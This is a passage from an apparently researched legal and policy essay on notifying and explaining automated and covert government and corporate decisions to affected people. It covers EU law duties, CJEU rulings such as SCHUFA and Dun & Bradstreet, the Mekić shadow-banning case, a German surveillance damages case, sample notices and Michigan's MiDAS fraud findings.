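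It is much weaker for people whom officials have examined or stopped. A deputy who searches a truck has usually seen the driver's licence, and could hand over a reference number on the spot for asking about the stop later. Air passenger data already include contact details. After six months, however, officials must mask the details that identify a passenger, and they need independent approval to see them again. An authority that waits years before writing would therefore have to unmask data the law meant to protect. It could avoid this by sealing matched people's contact details separately when the match occurs and using them only for the letter.

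Notifying the wrong person can also do harm. The registered owner of a car may be the driver's employer or spouse, and a letter describing the match could tell them where the driver spent the night. If the authority knows only the owner, it could say that the vehicle was matched but withhold the place and time until the driver comes forward with proof. Some drivers would never learn of the match, but that is better than revealing their movements to someone else.

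The EU rule requires notice only when the authority has identified the person, which avoids most of these problems. But analysts could then study someone's movements for months under a number and never have to notify them, as long as they avoided learning the person's name. An outside body should therefore be able to see long examinations of unnamed people and decide whether identifying them to notify them would do more good than harm.

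### The records a system must keep

No trigger works unless somebody can later establish that it occurred. The CJEU requires passenger units to document all the processing involved in screening, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. For notice to be possible, the record of each match would need to contain at least the following:

- the date and time, and a way to reach the person or a note that none exists
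- the version of the program and the criteria, thresholds and databases it was using
- the data that produced the match, and where each item came from
- who reviewed the match, what they decided and why
- who received the result, and what they did with it
- when the authority must next consider sending a letter

The version matters because criteria change. The EU rules require officials to review their criteria regularly, partly to reduce false matches. If officials overwrite the old criteria, someone who receives a letter three years later can't find out which criteria flagged them. The source of the data matters because a false match may start with an error in another agency's file, and correcting only the copy won't prevent another false match.

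Records often don't show what happened after a match was sent. The federal police may know that they sent a match to a border post but not what the officers there did. The receiving authority should have to report the outcome, even if an officer only glanced at a passport and let the traveller through. Without outcomes, the operator cannot tell which matches were false and has no basis for improving the criteria.

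For people who produced no match, the system should keep only totals. A permanent record that a program had read somebody's data on a certain day would be a new surveillance file. Dismissed matches are harder to handle, because deleting them protects privacy but removes evidence needed for accountability. One solution is to erase the travel or financial details soon after the dismissal and keep a short entry with the reason, the program's version and the sealed contact details until any notice is due. The authority could then publish how many matches it dismissed, which would reveal much of the false alarm rate even if few people received letters.

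These entries would form a list of innocent people whom a police program had once flagged as suspicious. Investigators would be tempted to consult it, and an old false match could then count against someone in a new inquiry. The body that supervises notification should hold the list, and investigators should not be able to search it.

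## What EU law already requires people to be told

Four EU laws contain limited duties to inform people, but EU law has no general duty to tell them afterwards about a covert decision. The GDPR covers companies and most public offices, and a 2016 directive covers the police and other criminal justice authorities. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online platforms. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems, with strict rules for those it classes as high-risk. These laws mostly don't apply to the intelligence services, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The CJEU could apply its two-tier rule to searches of phone data only because the French law made telecommunications companies do the searching.

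Someone who doesn't know that a program flagged them needs a duty that requires the decision-maker to notify them without being asked and to disclose the particular decision. Most of the EU duties lack at least one of these requirements.

| Duty | Must the decider act unasked? | Does it reach covert decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes | Mostly in advance and in general terms |
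| GDPR, Article 15 | No | Yes, for people who ask |
| Police directive, Article 13 | Yes | In "specific cases", with wide exceptions |
| Police directive, Article 14 | No | Yes, for people who ask, with wide exceptions |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Yes | Yes, when a platform restricts a user |
| AI Act, Article 50(3) | Yes | It discloses certain biometric systems, but not in policing |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Yes, from December 2027 | It discloses the system but not the result |
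| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Only if the person finds out |

### Notices that come before the decision

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that uses personal data must tell people so without being asked. It must do this at the time it collects the data from the person, or normally within a month if it gets the data elsewhere. It must also disclose whether it makes solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement, and explain their logic and likely consequences.

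In *Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2025), the CJEU held that a Stockholm transport company whose ticket inspectors filmed passengers with body cameras was collecting data from the passengers themselves. The company therefore had to inform them at once, partly because a later deadline would have made hidden surveillance easier. A sign can carry the most important information, but drivers would learn from a sign about a plate-reading camera only that it reads their plates, not that a program found their route suspicious.

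The duties arise when an organisation obtains data, which is usually before it makes a decision. A woman who applies for housing benefit might read in a privacy notice that a program assesses every claim. It is less clear whether the office must write to her again if the program ranks her as a fraud risk. In *Másdi* (2024), a Hungarian case about Covid immunity certificates, the CJEU held that Article 14 also covers data that an authority generates, which should include a risk score. However, Article 14 lets an authority stay silent if a law expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects people's interests in some other way. The court held that this exception covers generated data too. A welfare ministry could therefore avoid the second notice by getting parliament to write the scoring into law, with suitable safeguards.

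An organisation can also withhold an Article 14 notice, without outside approval, if giving the notice would seriously impair the purpose of using the data.

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Proper review of every match by an official guards against wrong matches, but it also means the decision is no longer solely automated, so the office can argue that it need not tell the person a program was involved.

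### When a score counts as the decision

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU ruled on a different way of avoiding Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

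On SCHUFA's view, nobody could have given OQ a proper explanation, because the lender had made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and the agency, which did know, had decided nothing.

The judges reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was automated, and the German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The score was therefore a solely automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. That makes the agency responsible for explaining it. The later Dun & Bradstreet ruling addressed how full the explanation must be. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

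The same reasoning could cover a contractor that scores benefit claimants for a city, if officials rarely depart from its scores. It probably wouldn't cover a program whose matches officials mostly dismiss. A claimant would struggle to show how often officials follow the program's output, because the office holds the records. The ruling leaves open whether starting an investigation affects someone significantly enough for the rule to apply.

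Being refused a loan gave OQ a reason to ask questions, but a borrower whose score leads only to a slightly worse offer may never wonder why.

### Restrictions that can themselves stay secret

Article 15 gives people a right to ask what data an organisation holds about them and whether it has made solely automated decisions. The organisation normally has a month to answer. But Article 23 lets EU or national law restrict this right and the duties in Articles 13 and 14 for purposes that include national security, fighting crime, taxation and social security. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate. Where relevant, the law must also give people a right to be told about the restriction, "unless that may be prejudicial to the purpose of the restriction".

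That exception matters in practice. Suppose a taxpayer asks whether a fraud model has flagged her. If the tax office replies that it is restricting her right to know, she can guess that the model has flagged her, so the office will prefer to neither confirm nor deny it, as the British agencies do.

The rule could do more for people who haven't made a request. An office that withholds an Article 14 notice restricts the right of someone who knows nothing about the restriction. If the office had to tell them about it once doing so could no longer cause harm, this would amount to after-the-fact notification. The wording allows this reading, since the prejudice it mentions can end. But unlike the G10 Act, Article 23 sets no date for checking whether the prejudice has ended and doesn't require an outside body to check.

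### What the police must disclose

Each member state must write the police directive's rules into its own law. Under Article 13, police must make general information available about who they are, why they use personal data and how people can complain or ask for access to their data. Publishing this on a website is enough. "In specific cases" they must also give the individual further details, such as the legal basis, particularly if they collected the data without that person's knowledge. National law can let them delay, limit or omit these details to protect investigations, security or other people's rights.

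Article 13 is binding, unlike the Council of Europe's 1987 recommendation, but both concern data rather than decisions. Article 13 does not list the specific cases. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require police to mention automated decisions in a notice or in reply to a request.

Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises them and lets the person obtain human intervention. People can use that right only if they know a program made the decision. The directive's preamble mentions giving them specific information, but the article does not.

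The CJEU has since derived a stronger duty from Article 13. In *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024), Austrian police seized a man's phone after customs officers found cannabis in a parcel addressed to him. They tried twice to get into the phone without telling him or getting permission from a court or prosecutor. Like Alek Schott in Texas, he found out when an officer testified in his lawsuit. The CJEU held that a court or independent body must normally approve such access in advance, and that police must tell the person the grounds for the approval once doing so can no longer jeopardise their work.

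This is an active duty to inform people after a covert step, close to the German rule described in the Strasbourg court's *Klass* judgment. It may not extend to matches, because a program that compares plate records usually runs without an approval for each driver, so there are no grounds for approval to pass on. Still, the duty rests partly on the right to an effective remedy, which a wrongly matched driver also needs.

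When people ask the police for their data, the police can refuse without giving reasons. People can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf, but it may tell them only that it has made the necessary checks. In another case from 2023, the CJEU held that a court must be able to review that reply. The man who brought the case had a visible reason to ask for his data, because Belgian officials had refused him a security clearance for taking part in demonstrations.

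### An account that other users could not find

Private platforms also make covert decisions, and here EU law requires the kind of notice that a flagged person needs. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts a user's content to send that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. In it, the platform must state whether it used automated means and how the user can object.

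In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, wrote a newspaper article criticising a European proposal against child abuse material, then posted about the article on X. X hid his account from search suggestions, a practice known as shadow banning. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025), he realised something was wrong when other users told him they could not find him.

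X argued that Article 17 did not apply because it had hidden the whole account, not just one post. It also claimed to have informed Mekić three times, but all three dates fell after he had begun asking for his data. On 5 July 2024, the court found that X had broken the act by silently hiding the account and failing to provide a proper point of contact (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). Leerssen (2024) wrote in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* that, to his knowledge, this was the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the act.

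The day before, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) had ruled on Mekić's separate claim under the GDPR. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the court ordered X to explain the automated decision behind the restriction. X also had to give information about "reputation scores", labels and an internal system called Guano, which tracks the monitoring actions taken on an account. The penalty for not complying was €4,000 a day. X sent some of the information in August 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* records a further order for extensive access on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after Mekić first asked.

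Article 17 required X to tell Mekić about its decision without being asked, but he found out from other people. When a platform fails to notify someone, that failure is as hard to notice as the decision itself. Mekić had readers who looked for him and noticed that he was missing, but a user with a dozen followers might conclude that nobody was interested. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* describes another case, in which a court in Ghent, Belgium, ruled against Meta, which had not disclosed that it was making automated decisions.

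Someone therefore has to look for missing notices. A regulator could compare a platform's log of restrictions with the statements it sent, without waiting for a user to complain.

### The AI Act in December 2026

Article 26(11) of the AI Act will fill one of the gaps in the GDPR. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, will have to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system listed in Annex III that makes decisions about them or helps to make them (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). The listed uses include hiring, exams, public benefits, credit, policing and border control. The duty will apply even when an official takes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's duty may not.

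But the notice concerns the system and need not reveal what the system concluded. Under a passage of the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should also give the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. A benefits office could probably put all of this on its application form. A claimant whom the system ranked as a fraud risk would then receive the same notice as everybody else.

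Some of the most secretive uses fall outside the duty:

- When police use a high-risk system, Article 13 of the police directive applies instead, with all its exceptions.
- The AI Act does not apply at all to systems used only for national security, defence or the military.
- Annex III leaves out programs that detect financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring. According to the preamble, administrative work by tax and customs offices and anti-money-laundering units does not count as law enforcement either.

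Article 26(11) does not exempt immigration offices, so they should in principle tell asylum seekers when they use a listed system. But high-risk systems for migration, like those for policing, are registered in a non-public part of the EU's AI register, so a lawyer can't look up which system an office should have disclosed.

When police use facial recognition on recorded footage, the act requires them to document each use, show the records to supervisory authorities on request and send those authorities annual reports. It does not require police to tell the person they were looking for. Nikolay Glukhin, a protester in Moscow, said police there had identified him this way. Under the act, a protester identified this way might still learn of it only on arrest.

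Deployers do not have to send the Article 26(11) notice yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most rules on high-risk systems. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the fields affected.

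The regulation's preamble justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then. Late standards are a good reason to postpone tests of accuracy or robustness, but not to postpone telling claimants that an office uses a program. That requires no technical standard, although the office would need to know whether its program counts as high-risk.

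Operators of systems already in use get even more time. The act will apply to them only if they significantly change the system's design after the deadline. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that makes no such change has no final date for complying, which gives it a small incentive to keep an old model.

Article 86 of the act gives people a right to an explanation on request. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. According to an opinion piece published by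 AlgoSoc, the right is likely to have limited effect alongside the GDPR, partly because of this last condition.

The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so people have formally had this right since 2 August 2026, but it's doubtful that they can use it. The rules that define high-risk systems don't apply yet, and every system now in use predates the new deadline, which seems to put its operator outside the whole act for now. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators would have postponed the article if they had wanted to. Until a court decides, a deployer that refuses an explanation has the stronger argument based on the wording.

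One duty to inform people about biometric systems already applies. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people about an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system by the time they are first exposed to it. Biometric categorisation sorts people by features such as their faces. The act exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

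| AI Act duty | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Informing people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| Explaining decisions on request | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Informing people subject to new Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for older systems in public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| The same for older private systems | No date unless the design changes |

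### Who thinks to ask

OQ and the Belgian man each asked because of a refusal, but people whom a program flags without any visible result have no such reason to ask. In the earlier example of a million people, the program wrongly flagged about 1,000. If one in 200 of them suspected something and asked, the right of access would help about five people, even if the authority answered every request in full. The one-in-200 rate is invented, but better answers would not lead more of these people to ask.

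A second omnibus, proposed by the European Commission but not yet law, could make it harder for people to request their data. It would let organisations refuse or charge for requests they consider abusive. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, it would also let them do so when a request does not exclusively serve data protection. At present, the requester's motive does not matter. In *FT v DW* (2023), the CJEU held that a patient could demand a copy of his dental records without giving reasons, even if he wanted them to sue the dentist. Under the Commission's wording, X could have argued that Mekić was gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

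Article 22 now forbids solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission also wanted to rewrite it to permit them under certain conditions. The new wording would have allowed them for contracts even where a human could make the decision. EDRi warned that automation could become the default in employment and credit. Member states were less keen on the change, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text appeared to drop it.

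The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. Rudl sums it up in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) as protecting trade secrets, weakening data protection and releasing personal data for AI training. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations on the final text come next. Until they succeed, Articles 12 to 15 and 22 of the GDPR apply unchanged.

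People can use the right of access without suspecting anything. A campaign group could urge thousands of benefit claimants to ask whether a model has scored them, and some who had no idea would find out. Requesters don't have to give a reason, so under the present law the benefits office would have to deal with each request. If the Commission's version became law, the office could try to dismiss the whole campaign as abuse.

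## What a person needs in order to contest an opaque decision

Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's housing payments and sends her a letter whose only explanation is "We used an automated system in your case." She cannot tell whether the system judged her claim, compared her with other claimants or only sorted the post. If she says the decision is wrong, the office can ask what is wrong with it, and she won't be able to tell them.

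Officials sometimes work with equally bare information. Biltgen (2024) describes an EU court case about two people who had a right to enter the EU because they were married to EU citizens. German authorities had entered alerts about both in the Schengen Information System, a database that European border and police officers share. Neither alert gave a reason, so an officer in another country could see the alerts but could not tell from them whether the two people were dangerous.

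For the benefit claimant to do anything with her letter, it would need to contain at least six more things:

- The outcome. The program ranked her claim as a likely fraud, and an official stopped her payments on 3 March.
- The data. The program had two addresses for her. If one of them is her sister's, she has found the mistake and can probably prove it.
- The main reasons. The office may hold dozens of facts about her, and errors in most of them would have changed nothing.
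- The deadline for objecting, and the day from which it runs.
- The body that hears objections, how to reach it and what it charges.
- Somebody who can change the result. An adviser who can only read the program's answer back to her is no use.

The GDPR gives people a right to contest a solely automated decision but does not specify what should happen when they do. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) found four possible readings. An official could decide afresh without considering the program's result, decide with that result in view, or check the data and let the program decide again. The program could also run again with no one involved. If an official makes the new decision, it is no longer solely automated, so the person cannot contest it under the same rule.

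### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading EU ruling on how much an organisation must explain concerns a woman, called CK in court papers, who was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as too great a risk for the Austrian phone company. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic to her. The company had sent her a score and stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more.

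In October 2019 a federal administrative court ruled that this was not enough. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it thought the company had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing new since the judgment.

The little information CK had received also seemed to be wrong. It suggested that her credit was very good, yet she had been refused a cheap phone contract because of her rating. She challenged the city's refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to disclose her data, its mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it had disclosed.

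The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of a solely automated decision. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, even if the program is complex. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

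The judgment requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release with no legal force, adds that people should understand how the company used that data, which is just as important for finding a mistake.

The most useful word in the ruling for CK is "actually", because without it a company might describe its scoring only in general terms, or give an account that does not match the rating it sold. If the Vienna court confirms that there were two different results, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. CK can also demand the credit profile that the phone company received, since Article 15 covers data that a company generates about someone.

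A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other customers' data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. Giving a court this information also helps it check the explanation, since a judge can compare CK's score with those of customers whose data CK may not see.

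The ruling came more than five years after the first judgment in CK's favour. The phone company would not have to accept her as a customer even if Dun & Bradstreet gave her a perfect explanation.

### Why an explanation may not prove a mistake

The judges' suggestion about different data resembles a 2017 proposal by Wachter and colleagues that companies give people "counterfactual explanations". In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have agreed if they earned £45,000. More generally, a counterfactual explanation names some of the recorded facts behind a score and gives other values that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally it changes as little as possible, but several alternatives may be more useful than the smallest change, because an applicant may be able to pay off a debt but can't change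 their age.

Counterfactual explanations were attractive partly because they seemed to avoid the conflict with secrecy. A counterfactual shows applicants how the result depended on facts about them, without disclosing the program's inner workings or anyone else's data. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to provide such explanations even when a human took part in the decision. They believed the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but the CJEU has since found one.

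Counterfactuals were meant to help people both contest a decision and get a better one next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that these purposes need different information. People who want a better result next time can accept that the program judged them correctly and change their circumstances, but those who contest a decision believe that the program misjudged them, so they need evidence of an error.

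A simplified version of one of their examples shows why a counterfactual may not supply it. A lender wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50 per cent, but its faulty program approves people whose chance is between 25 and 75 per cent. The program refuses an applicant with a 20 per cent chance, and the lender tells her that it would have approved her at 26 per cent. She objects that the lender should treat two such similar people alike. She has found a real error, but it lies in the approval at 26 per cent, because the lender was right to refuse her by its own standard.

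Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other common methods. One estimates which facts raised or lowered a score, and the other finds a set of facts that was enough to determine the result. Even when a person is right to find such an explanation odd, the explanation shows only that the program makes a mistake about someone similar, as most programs do.

Explanations can also be hard to follow. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts on AI and law several standard types of explanation for an example credit decision. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six interviews. The researchers concluded that the explanations were difficult to understand and lacked information, and they could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study was small, but people without legal training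 would probably struggle more.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards.

The most straightforward ground for contesting a decision is a wrong fact in the record. If the program would have approved a loan applicant with the correct data, the lender can keep refusing her only by doubting its own program. Applicants therefore need to see the data the program used. They also need limited query access, which lets them run the program on a few alternative inputs and see the resulting decisions.

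Another is disagreement between equally accurate models. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a developer trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

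The disagreement between the models does not mean there is a 30 per cent chance that her refusal was wrong, and it may still have been correct. But the disagreement does show that her result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for an official to look at her case. Agreement between the models would not rule out an error, because models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake.

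The remaining kind is evidence that the program never used. If software flags a student for cheating on an essay, the student can show dated drafts. The flag may have been reasonable given the data the software had, but a teacher who sees the drafts should withdraw the accusation.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all of this already. The argument is strong for people's own data and a chance to state their case, but weaker for query access and comparisons between models, neither of which the CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to provide.

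### What each demand would give away

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the decision-maker and the person contesting the decision both want the right answer, but they acknowledge that this is not true in many disputes. A smuggler, for example, may contest a match only to learn how to avoid the next one. How much each demand would reveal depends on whether the authority is protecting a business or a security operation.

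| What the person wants | Risk to a trade secret | Risk to a security operation |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | None | High during an investigation, usually low afterwards |
| Their own data | Low | Can expose an informant or a camera |
| The main reasons | Some | High while the criterion is in use |
| What would have changed the result | Low for a single answer | High, because it is advice on avoiding a match |
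| How many equally good models disagree | Low | Low, though it hints at how close the case was |
| Query access | Grows with each query | Very high |
| A chance to add evidence | None | None |
| The deadline and the reviewing body | None | None |

Query access is the most dangerous of these. Smugglers who would otherwise need ten well-chosen trips to work out a program's rule could do it with ten questions. Instead, the person could send an outside body documents that correct the record, and that body would run the program once on the corrected data. A smuggler would learn little this way, because he would get only one answer, about facts he had to prove.

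The solution in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should usually work for trade secrets, because a formula does not lose its value when a judge reads it. Intelligence services are harder to satisfy because, under what they call the third-party rule, a service may not pass on another service's information without permission, even to a court.

### Who has to prove that secret surveillance was unlawful

*Darlegungs- und Beweislast im Amtshaftungsprozess* (2025), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), concerns a man whom the country's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, had under surveillance. His case shows that a notice may be of little use in court.

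From 3 November 2017 to 5 April 2018, the interior ministry authorised the BfV to intercept his calls and open his post. For about two months of that period, the BfV could also use devices to locate or identify his phone. The G10 Commission reviewed these measures and found them permissible, necessary and proportionate. After they ended, the BfV wrote to him about them and told him that he could go to an administrative court, as intended under the G10 Act.

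He asked for more information, and the BfV refused. He then sued in the administrative courts, where the state must prove it was entitled to intrude. The government conceded that the surveillance had been unlawful, but said it did so only because secrecy prevented it from giving its reasons. Both sides declared the cases settled, so the courts ruled only on costs.

When he sued in a civil court for €200,000 in compensation, the government argued that the surveillance had been lawful after all. It told the court that he had been suspected of involvement in planned attacks on airports, had access to chemicals, and had attended a meeting about obtaining chemicals abroad for attacks in Germany. It supported this with two official statements from a state intelligence office, and argued that it could not add more because its sources had not released the information.

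The first court dismissed his claim, but an appeal court in Hamm awarded him €10,000. The undisputed facts were that he was born in Egypt, had trained as a pharmaceutical representative, had a doctor and a pharmacist in his family, and had repeatedly visited a particular mosque. The appeal court found that these facts were not even a vague sign that he had been preparing a crime.

On 13 February 2025 the BGH set the award aside and sent the case back to Hamm. The judges gave several reasons:

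- Someone who claims damages from the state must prove that officials acted unlawfully. Courts presume that officials obey the law, and here the G10 Commission had also approved the surveillance.
- The government's concession did not bind it in the civil case. The man could have asked the administrative courts for a judgment based on the concession, but he had agreed to end those cases without one.
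- Officials have some latitude when they assess a suspicion. If the facts they relied on were right, he must show that no reasonable official could have drawn the same conclusion from them.
- A party that alone knows the facts must normally disclose what it reasonably can. The government had done so, because further details could expose informants or damage cooperation with other services.
- The judges could not read the files in secret, because German civil procedure does not provide for this. Ordering the man to keep the contents confidential would not help, since he would still learn them.

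The man has to disprove a suspicion without seeing what it was based on. The BGH considered this acceptable because an independent body had already examined the surveillance. But that body decided in secret, without hearing his side, and its approval now counts against him.

The judges held that the burden of proof stays with the claimant at least where the G10 Commission has approved the surveillance. The government's position would therefore be weaker if no independent body had checked an automated match, although courts would still presume that officials had acted lawfully. The judges also recognised that a serious and unlawful intrusion into someone's privacy can justify compensation even if no official was at fault, but the person would still have to prove that the intrusion was unlawful.

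A law on automated matches could distribute the burden differently. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the court counted it against the state that it had no duty to record its use of facial recognition. By similar reasoning, a court could presume that a match was wrong if the agency cannot produce a record of it or will not show it to a judge. This would be fair to the agency only if judges were allowed to read the record without showing it to the person.

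The case also shows how a notice can lead people to give up evidence they later need. The man had the BfV delete the data it had collected about him. When he later argued that it had tracked his movements, nobody could check, and the BGH refused to make the government supply the missing information because he had requested the deletion. The law had allowed the BfV to keep data that a court might need. Someone who has just learned about surveillance will naturally want the data deleted, so a notice should warn them to wait before requesting it.

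### Two notices for the same match

Owen Pryce, an invented van driver, delivers parts for dialysis machines. In May 2026 a customs agency's program flagged his van, and police searched it and found nothing. The program had counted four short trips to a border town, but Pryce had made only two of them. The other two were made by another van whose plate a camera had misread, and nobody at the agency has noticed the mistake.

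Suppose the agency has since replaced the program and no longer needs to protect it. It could send Pryce a full notice:

> On 12 May 2026 our program matched your van, registration KV 4471, as a possible smuggling risk, so we asked Northfield police to stop you. They searched the van for 50 minutes and found nothing. We and the police still have the match on file. The program used camera records of trips to Easterby on 28 April and on 2, 6 and 9 May. We enclose the times and photographs. The main reason for the match was that you appeared to make four trips in two weeks, each lasting less than three hours. If the program had counted two trips, it would not have matched your van. We also tested 50 equally accurate versions of the program, and 19 of them would not have matched it. If our records are wrong, or if there is something the program did not know, you can write to the Match Review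 Office within three months of receiving this letter. The Office is independent of us and charges nothing. You can ask it to run the program again with up to five corrections. It can see our whole file, cancel the match, order us and the police to correct our records, and award you compensation. If you disagree with its decision, you can go to the administrative court. We will keep the records until the three months have passed or your case is over. If you may want to object, we suggest not asking us to delete them before then, because you may need them as evidence.

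Pryce can compare the dates with his delivery log and point out the two trips he did not make. If the agency still used the program, the same letter would teach smugglers how to avoid it. The agency would have to leave out the trips and the comparison with other versions. The Office could still find the error by asking Pryce about a much longer period than the one that mattered. He would have to trust it to make the comparison properly, since he could not do so himself. The security-limited notice might look like this:

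> On 12 May 2026 Northfield police stopped and searched your van, registration KV 4471, because our program had matched it as a possible smuggling risk. They found nothing, but we and the police still have the match on file. The program used records of where your van had been. We cannot yet tell you which records it used or why they led to a match, because that could help people evade the program, which we still use. The Match Review Office, which is independent of us, has read our file and allowed us to withhold this information until 1 December 2027, when we must send it to you or ask the Office for permission again. You can object now, for free. You can send the Office anything that shows where your van was between 1 March and 12 May 2026 and who was driving it, such as delivery logs or fuel receipts. The Office will compare this with our file and run the program again if it finds a mistake.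 It can cancel the match, order us and the police to correct our records, and award you compensation, even if it cannot yet tell you what the mistake was. You can also go to the administrative court, where we must show the judge our file and prove that the match justified the search. The three-month time limit for going to court will start only when you receive our reasons. We will keep the records until it has passed or your case is over, and we ask you not to request their deletion before then.

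## What happened when people were notified

Owen Pryce's letter can only help him if he reads it and writes back. Welfare agencies sent out tens of thousands of automated accusations in Michigan and hundreds of thousands in Australia, and few of the people they accused appealed. Both agencies had to contact people to collect money, so neither scheme was as secret as the Border Patrol's license plate readers. But the two cases are good tests of the later steps, from the arrival of a notice to the correction of an error.

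### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims, including claims that had already ended. If a claim looked suspicious, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer in time, the program concluded that they had committed fraud.

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a March 2021 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, reproduces the questionnaire that claimants received. The form mentioned a "question of eligibility and/or qualification" without explaining what the question was, and it gave almost no warning that not responding would count as fraud. A later notice gave the reason for the supposed overpayment but not for the fraud finding, stating only that the claimant had "intentionally misled and/or concealed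 information". The penalty could be two to four times the overpayment, and claimants had 30 days to protest.

Many people did not see the notice within that time because the agency put it in the online account they had used to claim benefits, which they had little reason to open afterwards. Teddy Broe was one of them, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), which took the claimants' allegations as true at that stage of the case. In July 2014, the agency decided that he had been ineligible for benefits he received in 2013. When he found out and wrote to the agency in April 2015, it was demanding more than $8,000. It took his tax refunds in May, rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered and decided in his favour in November.

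Mailed notices could also fail to reach people. The agency mailed three fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk to a house where her ex-husband lived but she did not. Delivery also doesn't prove that someone read a notice. Somebody opened Patti Cahoo's online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings. She thought she had probably seen the documents but did not know whether she had read them.

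In December 2014, the agency notified Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, and he protested in time. A hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which still took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency cancelled its findings that September, three weeks after he sued.

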